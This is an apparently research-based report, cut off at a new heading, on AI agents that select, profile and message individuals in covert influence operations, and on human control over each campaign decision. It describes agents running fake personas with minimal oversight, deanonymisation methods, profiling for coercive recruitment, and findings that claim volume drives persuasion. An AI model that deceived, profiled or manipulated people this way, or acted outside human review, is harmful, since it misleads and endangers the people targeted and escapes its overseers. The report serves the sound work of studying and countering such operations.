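# AI agents that select and message individuals in information operations, and human control over them

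## What information operations are and which decisions a machine can take in them

An information operation is an organised effort to change what an audience believes or does, often with its sponsor hidden. People used to do almost all the work of studying the audience, writing posts and answering replies. An AI system can now select a specific person, infer from their posts what would influence them, and message them under an invented name before anyone in the sponsoring organisation has reviewed the choice of target.

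The United States military has asked for something close to this. The Intercept (2025) reported that Special Operations Command, the headquarters for American special forces, wanted software to scrape online discussion, answer posts and suppress opposing arguments. The command also wanted to use the profiles of people who dispute its messages to write a "more targeted message to influence that specific individual or group". Others have gone ahead with cruder systems. Citing US officials and security researchers, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in The New York Times that Iran, China and groups in Israel had let hundreds of AI agents open fake social media accounts and fill them with false posts, with little human involvement.

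The field has no settled vocabulary, as Wanless and Pamment (2019) found in *How Do You Define a Problem Like Influence?* when they reviewed the terms that governments, industry and the media use. A US military definition quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2021) is wider than the one above and includes disrupting an enemy's decision-making during military operations. "Psychological operations" is a narrower term, which the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025) applies to planned efforts to influence the emotions, reasoning and behaviour of foreign governments, organisations, groups and individuals. AI companies and social platforms mostly use the term "influence operations", which in this report means the same as information operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a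 report on how people have misused the company's Claude models, defines them as involving deception or covert influence.

Trying to change people's behaviour does not in itself make an operation objectionable, since advertisers and health ministries do it too. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* begins with the examples of billboards, campaign videos and polio vaccination drives, and proposes judging an operation by how open it is about its origin, the quality of its content and what it calls on people to do. Not every operation aims to persuade. According to Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Russian campaigns now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about.

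### Broadcast, segment and individual

An operation can broadcast to whoever is listening, message a segment of people who share some attribute, or approach one individual. Each of these requires the sender to know more about the recipient than the one before. Anthropic's report has an example of each. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare material for an FM radio station. A commercial platform aimed at Malaysia sorted voters by constituency, using census and electoral data for all 222 seats. In an operation that Anthropic linked to an Iranian opposition movement, an AI agent imitated a real activist's Telegram account and held live conversations with his contacts.

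The channel does not reliably show which of these is happening. The accounts that impersonated the activist also sent one fabricated headline by private message to more than 30 contacts at once, without tailoring the words to any of them. For the purposes of control, an approach is individual only if facts about one person shape the decision to contact them or the words they receive.

### Seven decisions in a campaign

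Suppose a foreign government wants the residents of a port town to vote down a harbour expansion. Its campaign involves seven decisions.

1. The goal: to win over supporters of the expansion, for instance, or to keep them at home on polling day.
2. The population searched: everyone who posts in the town's online groups, or only people who work at the harbour.
3. The individuals selected: which members of that population to approach, such as a ferry worker who has complained about noise.
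4. The message: which argument to put to the ferry worker, and in what words.
5. The timing and account: when to write, and from behind which identity.
6. The reply in a live conversation: what to write back when the ferry worker disagrees, or asks who is writing.
7. The revision of the plan after results: which arguments to drop, and whom to try next.

Population, individuals, message, and timing and account make up the targeting decision. Yayboke's *Channeling Augustus* uses a simpler division, between what an operation says and "to whom and when", and argues that American planners have neglected targeting and timing. Yayboke, who is also an executive at an AI company, would have agents suggest times and places to operators and commanders, with several points of human control. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026), a framework for simulating campaigns on an artificial platform, follows a campaign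 through planning, platform action, exposure, interpretation, measurement and adaptation. That sequence suits a simulation, but for questions of control it mixes what the sponsor does with exposure and interpretation, which happen among the audience and which no one on the sponsor's side decides. The seven decisions cover only choices made by the sponsor or the sponsor's software.

Some of these decisions are also made much more often than others. A sponsor may set the goal once and choose the population a few times, but the selection, message and timing are decided for every person approached, and replies are decided many times within one conversation.

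### Agents, personas and the loop

A chatbot that drafts a post on request makes decisions only about the message. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, memory and accounts that takes a series of actions towards a goal without step-by-step instructions. In principle, it can make every decision after the goal is chosen. It usually works through a persona, an invented identity behind which an account posts or converses. Choosing the persona is part of the decision about timing and account, but the persona also shapes each message and reply. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda Factories*, found that the stance, tone and style assigned to a persona influenced a system's output more than the choice of AI model did, and that personas expressed their views more strongly in back-and-forth exchanges than in single replies.

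Olejnik describes arrangements that range from manual to automatic. In a manual operation, a person decides what to post and when, perhaps with AI help on drafts or translation. In a semi-automatic one, software generates and scores the drafts, and a person selects and schedules them. In an automatic one, a person sets only the rules and objectives, and software does everything else, including approving texts for posting. An approval stage in a system's design therefore doesn't prove that a person reviews the texts.

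The usual terms for a person's role in such a system come from the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished robots that can select targets and use force only on a human command (human in the loop), robots that act under an operator who can override them (on the loop), and robots that act with no human input (out of the loop). For messages, "in the loop" means that an action waits until a person approves it, "on the loop" means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" means that nobody reviews the action before or while it happens. A campaign can combine all three, since the level of human control can differ from one decision to another.

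| Decision | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A person writes or approves the aim | The system sets sub-goals while a person watches | The system sets sub-goals that no one sees |
| Population searched | A person approves each search before it starts | A person can halt a search under way | The system widens or narrows the search alone |
| Individuals selected | A person approves each name | A person sees the names and can strike some off | The system contacts whomever it ranks highest |
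| Message | A person approves each text | Texts go out while a person reads along and can stop them | Texts go out unread |
| Timing and account | A person approves the moment and the persona | The system keeps a schedule that a person can interrupt | The system picks both |
| Live reply | Each reply waits for a person | A person follows the conversation and can break it off | The conversation runs unread |
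| Revision after results | A person approves each change of plan | The system changes course and a person can reverse it | The system changes course from the results alone |

Human approval is most disruptive in live replies, because someone chatting expects an answer within minutes. A queue of drafts awaiting review would slow the exchange and perhaps expose the operation. A sponsor who wants to converse with thousands of people at once therefore has a strong reason to remove the reviewer from live replies, regardless of how the other six decisions are made.

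### Why "minimal oversight" is ambiguous

Descriptions of human oversight often leave out which decisions it covers. Anthropic writes that a fake-news operation in Bangladesh ran "with minimal human oversight" once its operator had set it up. A Special Operations Command spokesman told The Intercept that Pentagon policy requires "human oversight and decision-making" for all its AI. Either phrase would fit a campaign in which a person approves the goal and sees none of the individual choices. If such a campaign wrote once to each of 5,000 people, picked a time and an account for each, and then sent each person four replies, it would make 35,000 choices under one approval: 5,000 of recipient, 5,000 of message, 5,000 of timing and account, and 20,000 of reply. The sponsor could truthfully say that a human authorised the campaign, even though no human decided to contact any of those people.

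The loop terms have the same problem when people apply them to a whole system. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, notes that many who speak of a human "in the loop" never specify which loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law review article by a US Army lawyer, collects the contradictions that result. James Baker, a former judge, holds that a human is always in the loop, because a human writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a human who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. The two could therefore classify the same machine differently. DiNapoli gives the everyday example of adaptive cruise control, where the driver is in the loop if the process in question is driving the car, and on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead.

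DiNapoli concludes that the Pentagon should drop the "in the loop" vocabulary and ask how much control people have over the whole system of humans and machines. For influence campaigns, the smaller change of applying the label to one decision at a time would help a lot. The human Baker describes would then be in the loop for the decision about the goal, and possibly for no other decision.

DiNapoli also complains that the labels have no minimum standard for the quality of human involvement, a problem that the repair above does not fix. A person who presses a button every time a light comes on is as much "in the loop" as one who studies each case. In 2012, Human Rights Watch dealt with this problem by classing weapons under very limited supervision as out of the loop, whatever their designers called them. Theories of meaningful human control try to set the missing standard by specifying the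 information, time, competence and authority that a person needs to change the outcome and answer for it.

### Why individual attention used to be scarce

Before language models, anyone running an operation who wanted to message people individually had to hire staff to do it. The best-documented case is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" whose staff posed as Americans online around the 2016 presidential election. According to the Department of Justice, which announced charges against it in 2018, the agency employed hundreds of people, from creators of fictitious personas to technical and administrative staff, on a budget of millions of dollars a year. Prosecutors alleged, as KETR reported, that the staff also tracked how their posts performed, a task they did by hand and an agent might now do.

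Individual contact was a small part of that effort. The agency kept a list of Americans whom its employees had approached through false personas and asked for help. The list recorded each person's contact details, a summary of their political views and what they had been asked to do. By late August 2016 it held just over 100 names, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018). It undercounts one-to-one exchanges because it covers only people whom the agency tried to recruit as helpers, but about 10 million people saw the Russian campaign's political advertisements, according to a Facebook estimate cited by Defense One (2018).

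Staff time accounts for much of this. Three hundred employees, each working 2,000 hours a year on nothing else, could give 600,000 people one hour each. That hour has to cover reading about the person, writing an opening message and keeping up the conversation. Doubling the audience means doubling the staff, whereas an advertisement takes the same work to write however many people see it.

Military practice is similarly selective about which individuals to study. The Department of the Army's *Influence Process Activity* (2024), a manual for American psychological operations soldiers, describes research that soldiers do themselves and never quite finish. It sorts audiences into organisations, demographic sets, leaders and key communicators. Individuals appear mainly in the last two categories, presumably because someone whom many others follow or trust is worth the hours of research.

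Political microtargeting partly avoided the cost. Campaigns joined voter rolls to consumer data, divided the electorate into small segments and bought advertising for each. According to a USC Center on Public Diplomacy summary of her views, Jennifer Counter thinks social media and microtargeting have made it easier than ever to reach an audience of a few people. On the large platforms, software also chose which members of a segment saw an advertisement, so machines were selecting individuals without human review well before people talked about AI agents. But people still wrote the advertisements, everyone in a segment saw much the same text, and the advertisements could not answer questions.

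Language models have made the reading, writing and answering all cheaper. Olejnik ran a system that kept up personas and conversations on a single powerful laptop. It used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. This was a test of feasibility, and cheaper attention to individuals is not necessarily effective. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

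Operators may also keep decisions that they could delegate to a machine. In the hacking operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some agents worked for hours or days with minimal supervision, but people stayed heavily involved in choosing targets and reviewing results. Influence operators may have less reason to choose targets themselves, because they lose almost nothing when a message is wasted. How far have operators handed the seven decisions to machines, and what kind of human control over those decisions would change who receives a message and what it says?

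## How a system profiles people and selects whom to approach

A profile is a record of facts and guesses about one person, which an operator uses to decide whether and how to approach them. A system usually selects recipients in five steps. It collects data, links the accounts that belong to one person, infers traits the person never stated, scores each person, and lists everyone whose score is above a threshold. For the harbour campaign, a system might collect posts from the town's online groups and work out that a forum account and a Facebook page belong to the same ferry worker. It might then infer that the worker is undecided, estimate a 70% chance that the right argument would lead them to vote "no", and list them because the threshold is 60%.

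### Collecting data and linking accounts

Much of the data is public. *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that GoLaxy, a Beijing company, claims in internal documents leaked that year to collect 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese app WeChat, along with four million posts from X and 10,000 from Facebook. Other operators collect data from semi-private spaces. Anthropic's misuse report describes an operator working in Chinese who extracted messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. An Iranian security unit built a Firefox extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that harvested people's identities from social networks.

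Leaked databases can add information that people never post. A French-speaking criminal in the same report had merged several stolen French datasets, including one with about 400,000 telecom records, into a searchable service. The service was meant for fraud, but a propagandist could query it just as easily. Brett Benson, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University who has studied the GoLaxy files, thinks that AI now gives China a use for the data it has collected over the years. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* connects his view to the thefts from the US government's personnel office in 2015 and later from the Starwood hotel chain. That remains a guess, and GoLaxy says that its products rest mainly on open-source data.

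Pseudonyms used to protect people because linking an account to its owner took an investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI agent with web search could make that link. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and gave the agent a description of each person with names and links removed. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

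For larger groups, the researchers built a four-stage method. A model summarises what each account reveals about its owner, and a search finds the 100 accounts most similar to the person sought. Stronger models then pick the best candidate and check it, and a confidence score determines whether the system names a match or abstains. The researchers used this method to look for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the confidence cut-off set so that 99% of the matches were right, it found 45% of the people, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical technique.

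People who write more are easier to find. Among Reddit users who discussed films in two sets of forums, a version of the method linked 3% of those who mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who mentioned ten or more.

The Hacker News users were probably easy to match, since they had advertised the link themselves, and Lermen and colleagues warn that their success rates may overstate how well the method works on people who care about anonymity. Every person sought in the tests also had an account in the pool. If the ferry worker has never used the forum, any match is wrong, and a stranger's complaints end up in the profile that all the later steps rely on.

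### What language models can infer from text

A single post reveals little about its author. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) asked three models to guess the age, race, politics and other traits of 1,000 Twitter users from the text of one post. The users had stated these traits in a survey. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini mostly refused. Claude usually answered, and got race right 79% of the time, but 79% of the users were white, so answering "White" every time would have done as well. It correctly identified only 17% of the Black users. It got gender right 69% of the time and ideology 35%, compared with 54% and 31% for always giving the most common answer. On the other six traits, it did no better than that baseline.

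Many posts by the same person reveal far more. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked GPT-4o to tell Republicans from Democrats by what they wrote on subjects other than politics. They scored the answers using F1, a measure on which random guessing gets about 0.5 in this test and perfect answers get 1. Guesses from a Reddit user's comments in one forum scored 0.61. The score rose to 0.80 when the researchers combined each user's comments from all forums and counted only the model's most confident guesses. On a debating site, arguments about religion, science and health revealed more about people's politics than arguments about sport, music or fashion.

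Real populations would be harder to sort than these Reddit users, whose comments had won approval in either a conservative or a Democratic forum. The two groups were about equal in size, and the sample included nobody in between. By contrast, 29% of the survey sample that Pagan and colleagues used called themselves independents.

Long posting histories also reveal age and sex. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested a system that turns a person's posts into a network of linked facts and then queries it for one trait at a time. On 208 real Reddit users with an average of 450 comments each, it got sex right for 88.5% and age for 80.8%, counting an age range as right if it contained the true age. The researchers had first removed comments in which people stated their age or sex outright. On invented profiles, the system was right 86.7% of the time across eight traits that included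 income, occupation and place of birth. For each correct guess about a real user, it typically cited about 3% of the user's comments as evidence, so a few remarks among hundreds can be enough. Operators don't need such a system when the whole history fits into GPT-4o's input. Giving the history directly to GPT-4o worked better, with 94.8% right against 85.3% on the users that all the tested methods could handle.

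Personality is much harder to infer than age or party. Psychologists usually measure it on five scales, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, by asking people about themselves. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025), Zhu, Jin and Coifman gave three models transcripts of interviews in which American adults talked about recent events in their lives, and compared the models' ratings with the interviewees' own questionnaire answers. The best correlation on any item was 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and this accounts for about 7% of the differences between people. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that Peters and Matz had earlier found correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 using Facebook posts. Zhu and colleagues' questionnaire has only ten questions and is imprecise, which lowers their correlations somewhat. The model they tested for consistency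 gave nearly the same ratings on each run, so an operator who repeats the analysis to check it would mostly get the same mistakes.

Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. The evidence so far suggests that a system with access to years of someone's posts can make a good guess at their age, sex and political party. There is much less evidence that it can identify their psychological weak spots.

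### Choosing the score and the threshold

Once a system has a set of traits for each person, somebody still has to decide what makes a person worth approaching and express that as a score. The harbour campaign could rank residents by how undecided they seem, how many neighbours read their posts, or how angry they already are. The ferry worker might be near the top of one ranking and near the bottom of another, so whoever picks the score makes much of the decision about whom to approach before the system lists any names.

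The wording of an instruction can change whom a model selects. In their main experiment, Pagan and colleagues had the three models choose 10 posts out of 100 without telling them anything about who had written the posts. When the instruction asked for popular posts, the models on average chose men's and women's posts about equally often. When it asked for posts that would generate debate, men's share was 11.5 percentage points higher among the chosen posts than among the rest, though the instruction didn't ask for men. The experiment was about recommending posts, but an operator who asks a model for people likely to stir up debate could get a similarly skewed list without noticing.

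The threshold then determines how long the list is and how many people are on it by mistake. Suppose a system searches 1,000,000 people for a category to which 1% of them, or 10,000 people, belong. Its sensitivity is 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who belong, or 9,000. Its specificity is 95%, meaning that it passes over 95% of the 990,000 people who do not belong and wrongly flags the other 5%, or 49,500. The list has 58,500 names, and only about 15% of them belong on it.

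In general, if *p* is the share of the population that belongs to the category, the share of the list that belongs there is:

(sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The table compares this example with two variations, a stricter threshold and a commoner category. The figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Loose threshold, rare category | Strict threshold, rare category | Loose threshold, commoner category |
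|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population that belongs | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99.5% | 95% |
| Correct flags | 9,000 | 6,000 | 90,000 |
| Wrong flags | 49,500 | 4,950 | 45,000 |
| People on the list | 58,500 | 10,950 | 135,000 |
| Share of the list that belongs | 15% | 55% | 67% |

Tightening the threshold removes 47,550 people from the list without anyone looking at a name. Setting it is part of selecting individuals, one of the seven decisions, even though it resembles a technical setting. A commander who approves a plan to contact likely supporters but leaves the threshold to an engineer or the software's default has handed over a large part of that decision.

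High accuracy on a balanced sample doesn't mean that a system can reliably pick out people with a rare trait. Lee and colleagues tested nearly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. If a system with the same skill were looking for the 1% of a town's residents who might accept a bribe, its list would contain a much larger share of wrong names. The assumed sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95% are also generous for a hidden political trait, given that Khan and colleagues' system got even the sex of long-standing Reddit users wrong 11.5% of the time.

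A higher threshold helps only if guesses with higher scores are more likely to be correct. This was true of GPT-4o's confidence ratings in the test of party allegiance. Its guesses were about as good as chance when its confidence was lowest and scored above 0.8 when it was highest. One of the measures Lermen and colleagues used was less reliable. Even very similar pairs of accounts often belonged to different people, so the researchers had to add further comparisons by language models to separate likely matches from unlikely ones.

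### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy's files give an unusually detailed view of a company that claims to collect the data, pick the targets and write the messages. In April 2025 a security researcher sent Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt's Institute of National Security, a link to 399 pages of documents. They were nearly all in Mandarin, with what looked like technical diagrams and photographs of prominent Americans. Goldstein pasted chunks of them into a language model, then brought in Benson, who speaks Mandarin and told The Record that he was "very skeptical" at first. An employee unhappy with the pay and working conditions appears to have leaked the files, according to The New York Times, which reviewed them. Vanderbilt has since opened a public archive of the files, Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*.

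The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, founded GoLaxy. In the files, the company claims to have worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, and former US officials told the newspaper that American intelligence had information confirming this. GoLaxy is part of a large Chinese industry, described in *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), that sells "public sentiment" software to government offices, courts, universities and hospitals so they can learn of online criticism before it spreads. GoLaxy was already marketing such a monitoring system in 2009.

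Its newer product is the "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro. GoLaxy claims it can track swings in public opinion and the arguments of particular influential people, target individual internet users, and produce posts that support Beijing's positions or answer its critics. The company says GoPro can already "target in real time, create high-quality content and perform rapid counterattacks". Goldstein and Benson believe the files describe personas that are each made for a single target and adapt as they interact with that person.

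GoLaxy also claims to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress, while Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* reports at least 117 "sitting" lawmakers. All the members named in the files are Republicans, though the company probably collected data on Democrats too. GoLaxy says it also tracks more than 2,000 other American political and public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and supporters of President Trump, as well as journalists, scholars and entrepreneurs. The files do not show how detailed these profiles are or what GoLaxy does with them. A profile of a member of Congress could be little more than a voting record and a list of public statements.

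The files contain more about actual campaigns in Asia. When Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, GoLaxy identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and spread posts that played down opposition to the law. In December 2023, before Taiwan's presidential election, it recommended messages to exploit divisions among the Taiwanese. During the pandemic, it used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of Chinese policy, apparently with little effect. These examples don't prove that GoPro works as the company claims. The New York Times could not tell from the files whether GoLaxy had used the system to generate and distribute targeted propaganda automatically. US officials saw no evidence of GoLaxy campaigns in the United States.

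GoLaxy denied building a bot network or psychological profiles, said it had done no work on Hong Kong or elections, and called the newspaper's information "misinformation". It described itself as an independent business with no ties to any government body. After reporters contacted it, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website. Goldstein told The Record that he and his colleagues watched the pages disappear almost in real time. The deletions make the denial less believable, but they are not evidence of how well the product works.

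Accounts of GoLaxy differ mainly in how far they accept the company's description of its technology. In an essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson write that the company "is already undertaking such operations". Their university's announcement is more careful, saying that GoLaxy "apparently deployed" AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan (Vanderbilt University, 2025). Ohlberg reports that the fake accounts researchers found in the files are at an early stage of development and that fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing. In practice, most Chinese systems of this kind depend on human operators who use software to manage their work.

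The files are good evidence that GoLaxy collects data on named people at scale and has selected accounts for campaigns. But the only evidence that its software selects a person, writes to them and adapts to their replies without human help is still a sales claim. Most of the files are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 or 2023. They therefore largely predate the DeepSeek language models that GoLaxy's website was advertising by 2025, and are weak evidence of what its current system can do.

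### Profiling with Claude in three operations

Anthropic could see more of how its cases worked because the operators typed their requests into its models. The company labels each group with a code that begins with GTG, for "generative threat group".

GTG-54009 was building a commercial surveillance platform, probably for customers in the Gulf. Anthropic traced it to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The operator gave Claude batches of about 25 social media posts and asked for each poster's demographic group, location and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each finding. The platform sorted people into six groups: urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural. The results of Pagan and colleagues suggest that many of these labels were poor guesses if Claude had only one post from each person.

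The platform was mainly for surveillance, but parts of it could also be used for persuasion. Its briefings recommended counternarratives, and the operator had prepared more than 255 fake accounts. Anthropic banned the operator in June 2026, when the project was still a pilot. It found no evidence that S2T had used the later stages of its system, such as infiltrating private groups, against real targets.

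GTG-14010, an operator whose work matched the priorities of Chinese state security, sought informants to report on Uyghur fighters who had joined the new Syrian army. Claude used extracted chats to profile people who might be vulnerable because of money trouble, separation from their families or disillusionment with their cause. The operator also picked out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could put under pressure. Claude scored how approachable candidates were and drafted recruitment scripts in Syrian Arabic, and the operator offered some of the candidates payment. A persuasion campaign might use the same scores to find people open to its message rather than to recruit informants.

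The third operation, GTG-34007, was for surveillance. Its two units were linked to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and name 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Anthropic does not report how many accounts wrote the tweets, or any check that the 39 were what the unit took them for, so outsiders cannot work out the error rate.

None of the three ran a campaign that selected people and then tried to change their minds. The clearest example in Anthropic's report of profiling individuals to persuade them is the Iranian opposition operation that cloned an activist's Telegram account.

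### What a wrong flag costs

In the harbour campaign, a person who is wrongly flagged gets a message that doesn't suit them. The ferry worker may already have firm views, or no vote, and can ignore it. Being deceived by a fake neighbour is a harm, but usually a small one. Because messages cost so little to send, the sender can accept wasting 49,500 of them to reach 9,000 of the right people, and has little reason to tighten the threshold.

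A recruitment approach can do more damage. If a foreign intelligence service mistakes someone in Syria for a willing informant, that person might come under suspicion just for receiving the offer.

A profiling mistake in a security file can affect a person for years. Both Iranian units fed data into a shared system called "Arman", where a person's file held their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab labelled "action". In another case in Anthropic's report, a user with links to a Chinese police academy got Claude to write guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning, or watching their movements and communications. People often don't know that such files on them exist, so they can't correct them.

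Systems that try to predict behaviour add to the danger. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) studied leaked files from Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship system. Geedge's researchers explored how language models could combine location histories, browsing and social ties to predict what "harmful" people would do next. Outsiders don't know how accurate such predictions are. Benson and Goldstein argue that even poor predictions extend repression, because the state acts against harmless people by mistake and everyone else has reason to be afraid.

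Staff time used to limit the number of security files, as it limited individual messages. Spending an hour on each of the 58,500 people in the example would occupy 29 officers for a year, which is a good reason to set a strict threshold, but AI weakens that reason. Anthropic describes a Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit that once needed many teams of analysts and now produces thousands of investigations a month from a single office. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI makes surveillance cheaper rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. But a government that keeps looking for the same kind of person can still loosen its threshold when each file takes less staff time. In the example, going from the strict threshold to the loose one adds 47,550 files, 44,550 of them about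 people who do not belong to the category.

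## Whether messages tailored to one person persuade better

AI text persuades people, conversation persuades them more than a single message does, and knowing the recipient may add something further. Discussions of AI persuasion often fail to separate these effects, but only the last one gives a sponsor a reason to consult a profile when writing. Suppose a system profiles the ferry worker and writes to them about harbour noise, and they then turn against the expansion. The profile may have had little to do with the change. A decent argument from a stranger might have worked just as well, and so might the chance to argue back and get answers.

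Researchers can isolate the effect of tailoring by having the same model argue the same case to two randomly assigned groups. They give the model facts about each person in only one of the groups and tell it to use them. Because the assignment is random, a reliable difference in how far the two groups' opinions move must come from the tailoring. Comparing an AI's tailored message with a person's untailored one would not isolate this effect, because the writer also differs.

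Even this design measures only the value of what the model knows in advance, and people reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, imagines a chatbot that discusses housing with a voter, learns that the voter cares more about schools than transit, and reframes its argument accordingly. A model with no profile of the voter can do this too, so some of the measured effect of conversation may come from tailoring during the exchange.

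### How much personal data adds

The largest test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured all three effects on the same 0-to-100 scale of agreement with a political statement. In the study, 19 models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, some of whom instead read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

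| Effect | Comparison | Difference in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI text | A 200-word message against no persuasion | About 7 points |
| Conversation | A conversation against a message from the same model | 2.9 points (GPT-4o) and 3.6 points (GPT-4.5) |
| Knowing the recipient | A conversation with personal data against one without | 0.4 points |

The researchers report the gain from conversation both in points and as a percentage (41% and 52%), which implies a gain of about 7 points from the message alone.

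The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. The simplest was to tell the model what the person thought at the start and why, in the person's own words. The second was to train models on earlier conversations, along with those answers and nine other facts about each person, such as age, gender and party. In the third, another model used all this information to pick the reply that seemed most likely to persuade that person. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. The average gain was 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), so the benefit is probably real but very small.

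A smaller experiment seemed to show a much larger benefit. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms for ten minutes each. Each person debated either GPT-4 or another participant, and in half of the debates the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of bringing people closer to its side than a human opponent without it. GPT-4 without the information had 22% higher odds than the same human opponents, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents got no detectable benefit from the information.

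The gain from tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them, not the 81%. The article originally reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04), but that was a calculation error, which the researchers fixed in an *Author Correction* (2026). In the corrected estimate, the facts raised GPT-4's odds by 49%, with a confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher (P = 0.07). The researchers now write that they cannot conclusively establish an advantage from personalisation.

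An interval that wide is compatible with both no effect and a doubling of the odds, so the debate experiment doesn't contradict the larger one. The two experiments also differed in how much the model could write. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to use only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Tailoring might help more when messages are that short, because the model has to choose which argument to make, though neither team tested this.

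Earlier experiments with single messages also had conflicting results. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues summarise three of them in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), a working paper that preceded the debate article. Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political data and found that the tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive. Matz and colleagues found that messages fitted to psychological profiles were significantly more influential, and Simchon and colleagues found a slight gain from matching political advertisements to personality.

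### Volume of claims or personal fit

Personal data adds little to the persuasiveness of an AI conversation. The best predictor in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues was the number of factual claims that a fact-checker could look up. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the versions tested. The researchers also gave models one of eight instructions on how to argue. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the person's moral values did worse than the simple instruction.

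Olejnik concludes from this research that AI will influence people through masses of plausible claims, without needing to understand their psychology. He writes that untargeted strategies are "just as effective", which is a slight overstatement because personal data helped a little. But for a sponsor deciding where to spend effort, he is probably right about ordinary political argument, since instructing a model to use more evidence increased persuasion about five times as much as giving it a profile.

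Claims don't have to be true to persuade. Instructing one version of GPT-4o to use facts cut the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. But when the researchers told another model to make things up, it became no more persuasive.

The same pattern appears when AI competes with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. AI moved opinions by about 14 points. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved them by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and members of the public by 4.7. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. Coaching them with the AI that had out-persuaded them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

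The advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the length and pace of the debaters' messages. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This is good evidence that the AI was more persuasive because it delivered more material, but the restriction changed the length, speed and number of claims together, so we can't tell whether the number of claims alone was responsible.

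Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open why more claims persuade. Each claim might add a little, a long list might simply make a case look strong, or a person who hears more arguments might be more likely to hear the one that suits them. If the last explanation is right, a model that can make 37 claims about the harbour doesn't need to know in advance that the ferry worker cares about noise, because noise will come up anyway. A profile would then be most useful in an opening message to a stranger, where there is room for only one argument.

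### Whether people will have the conversation

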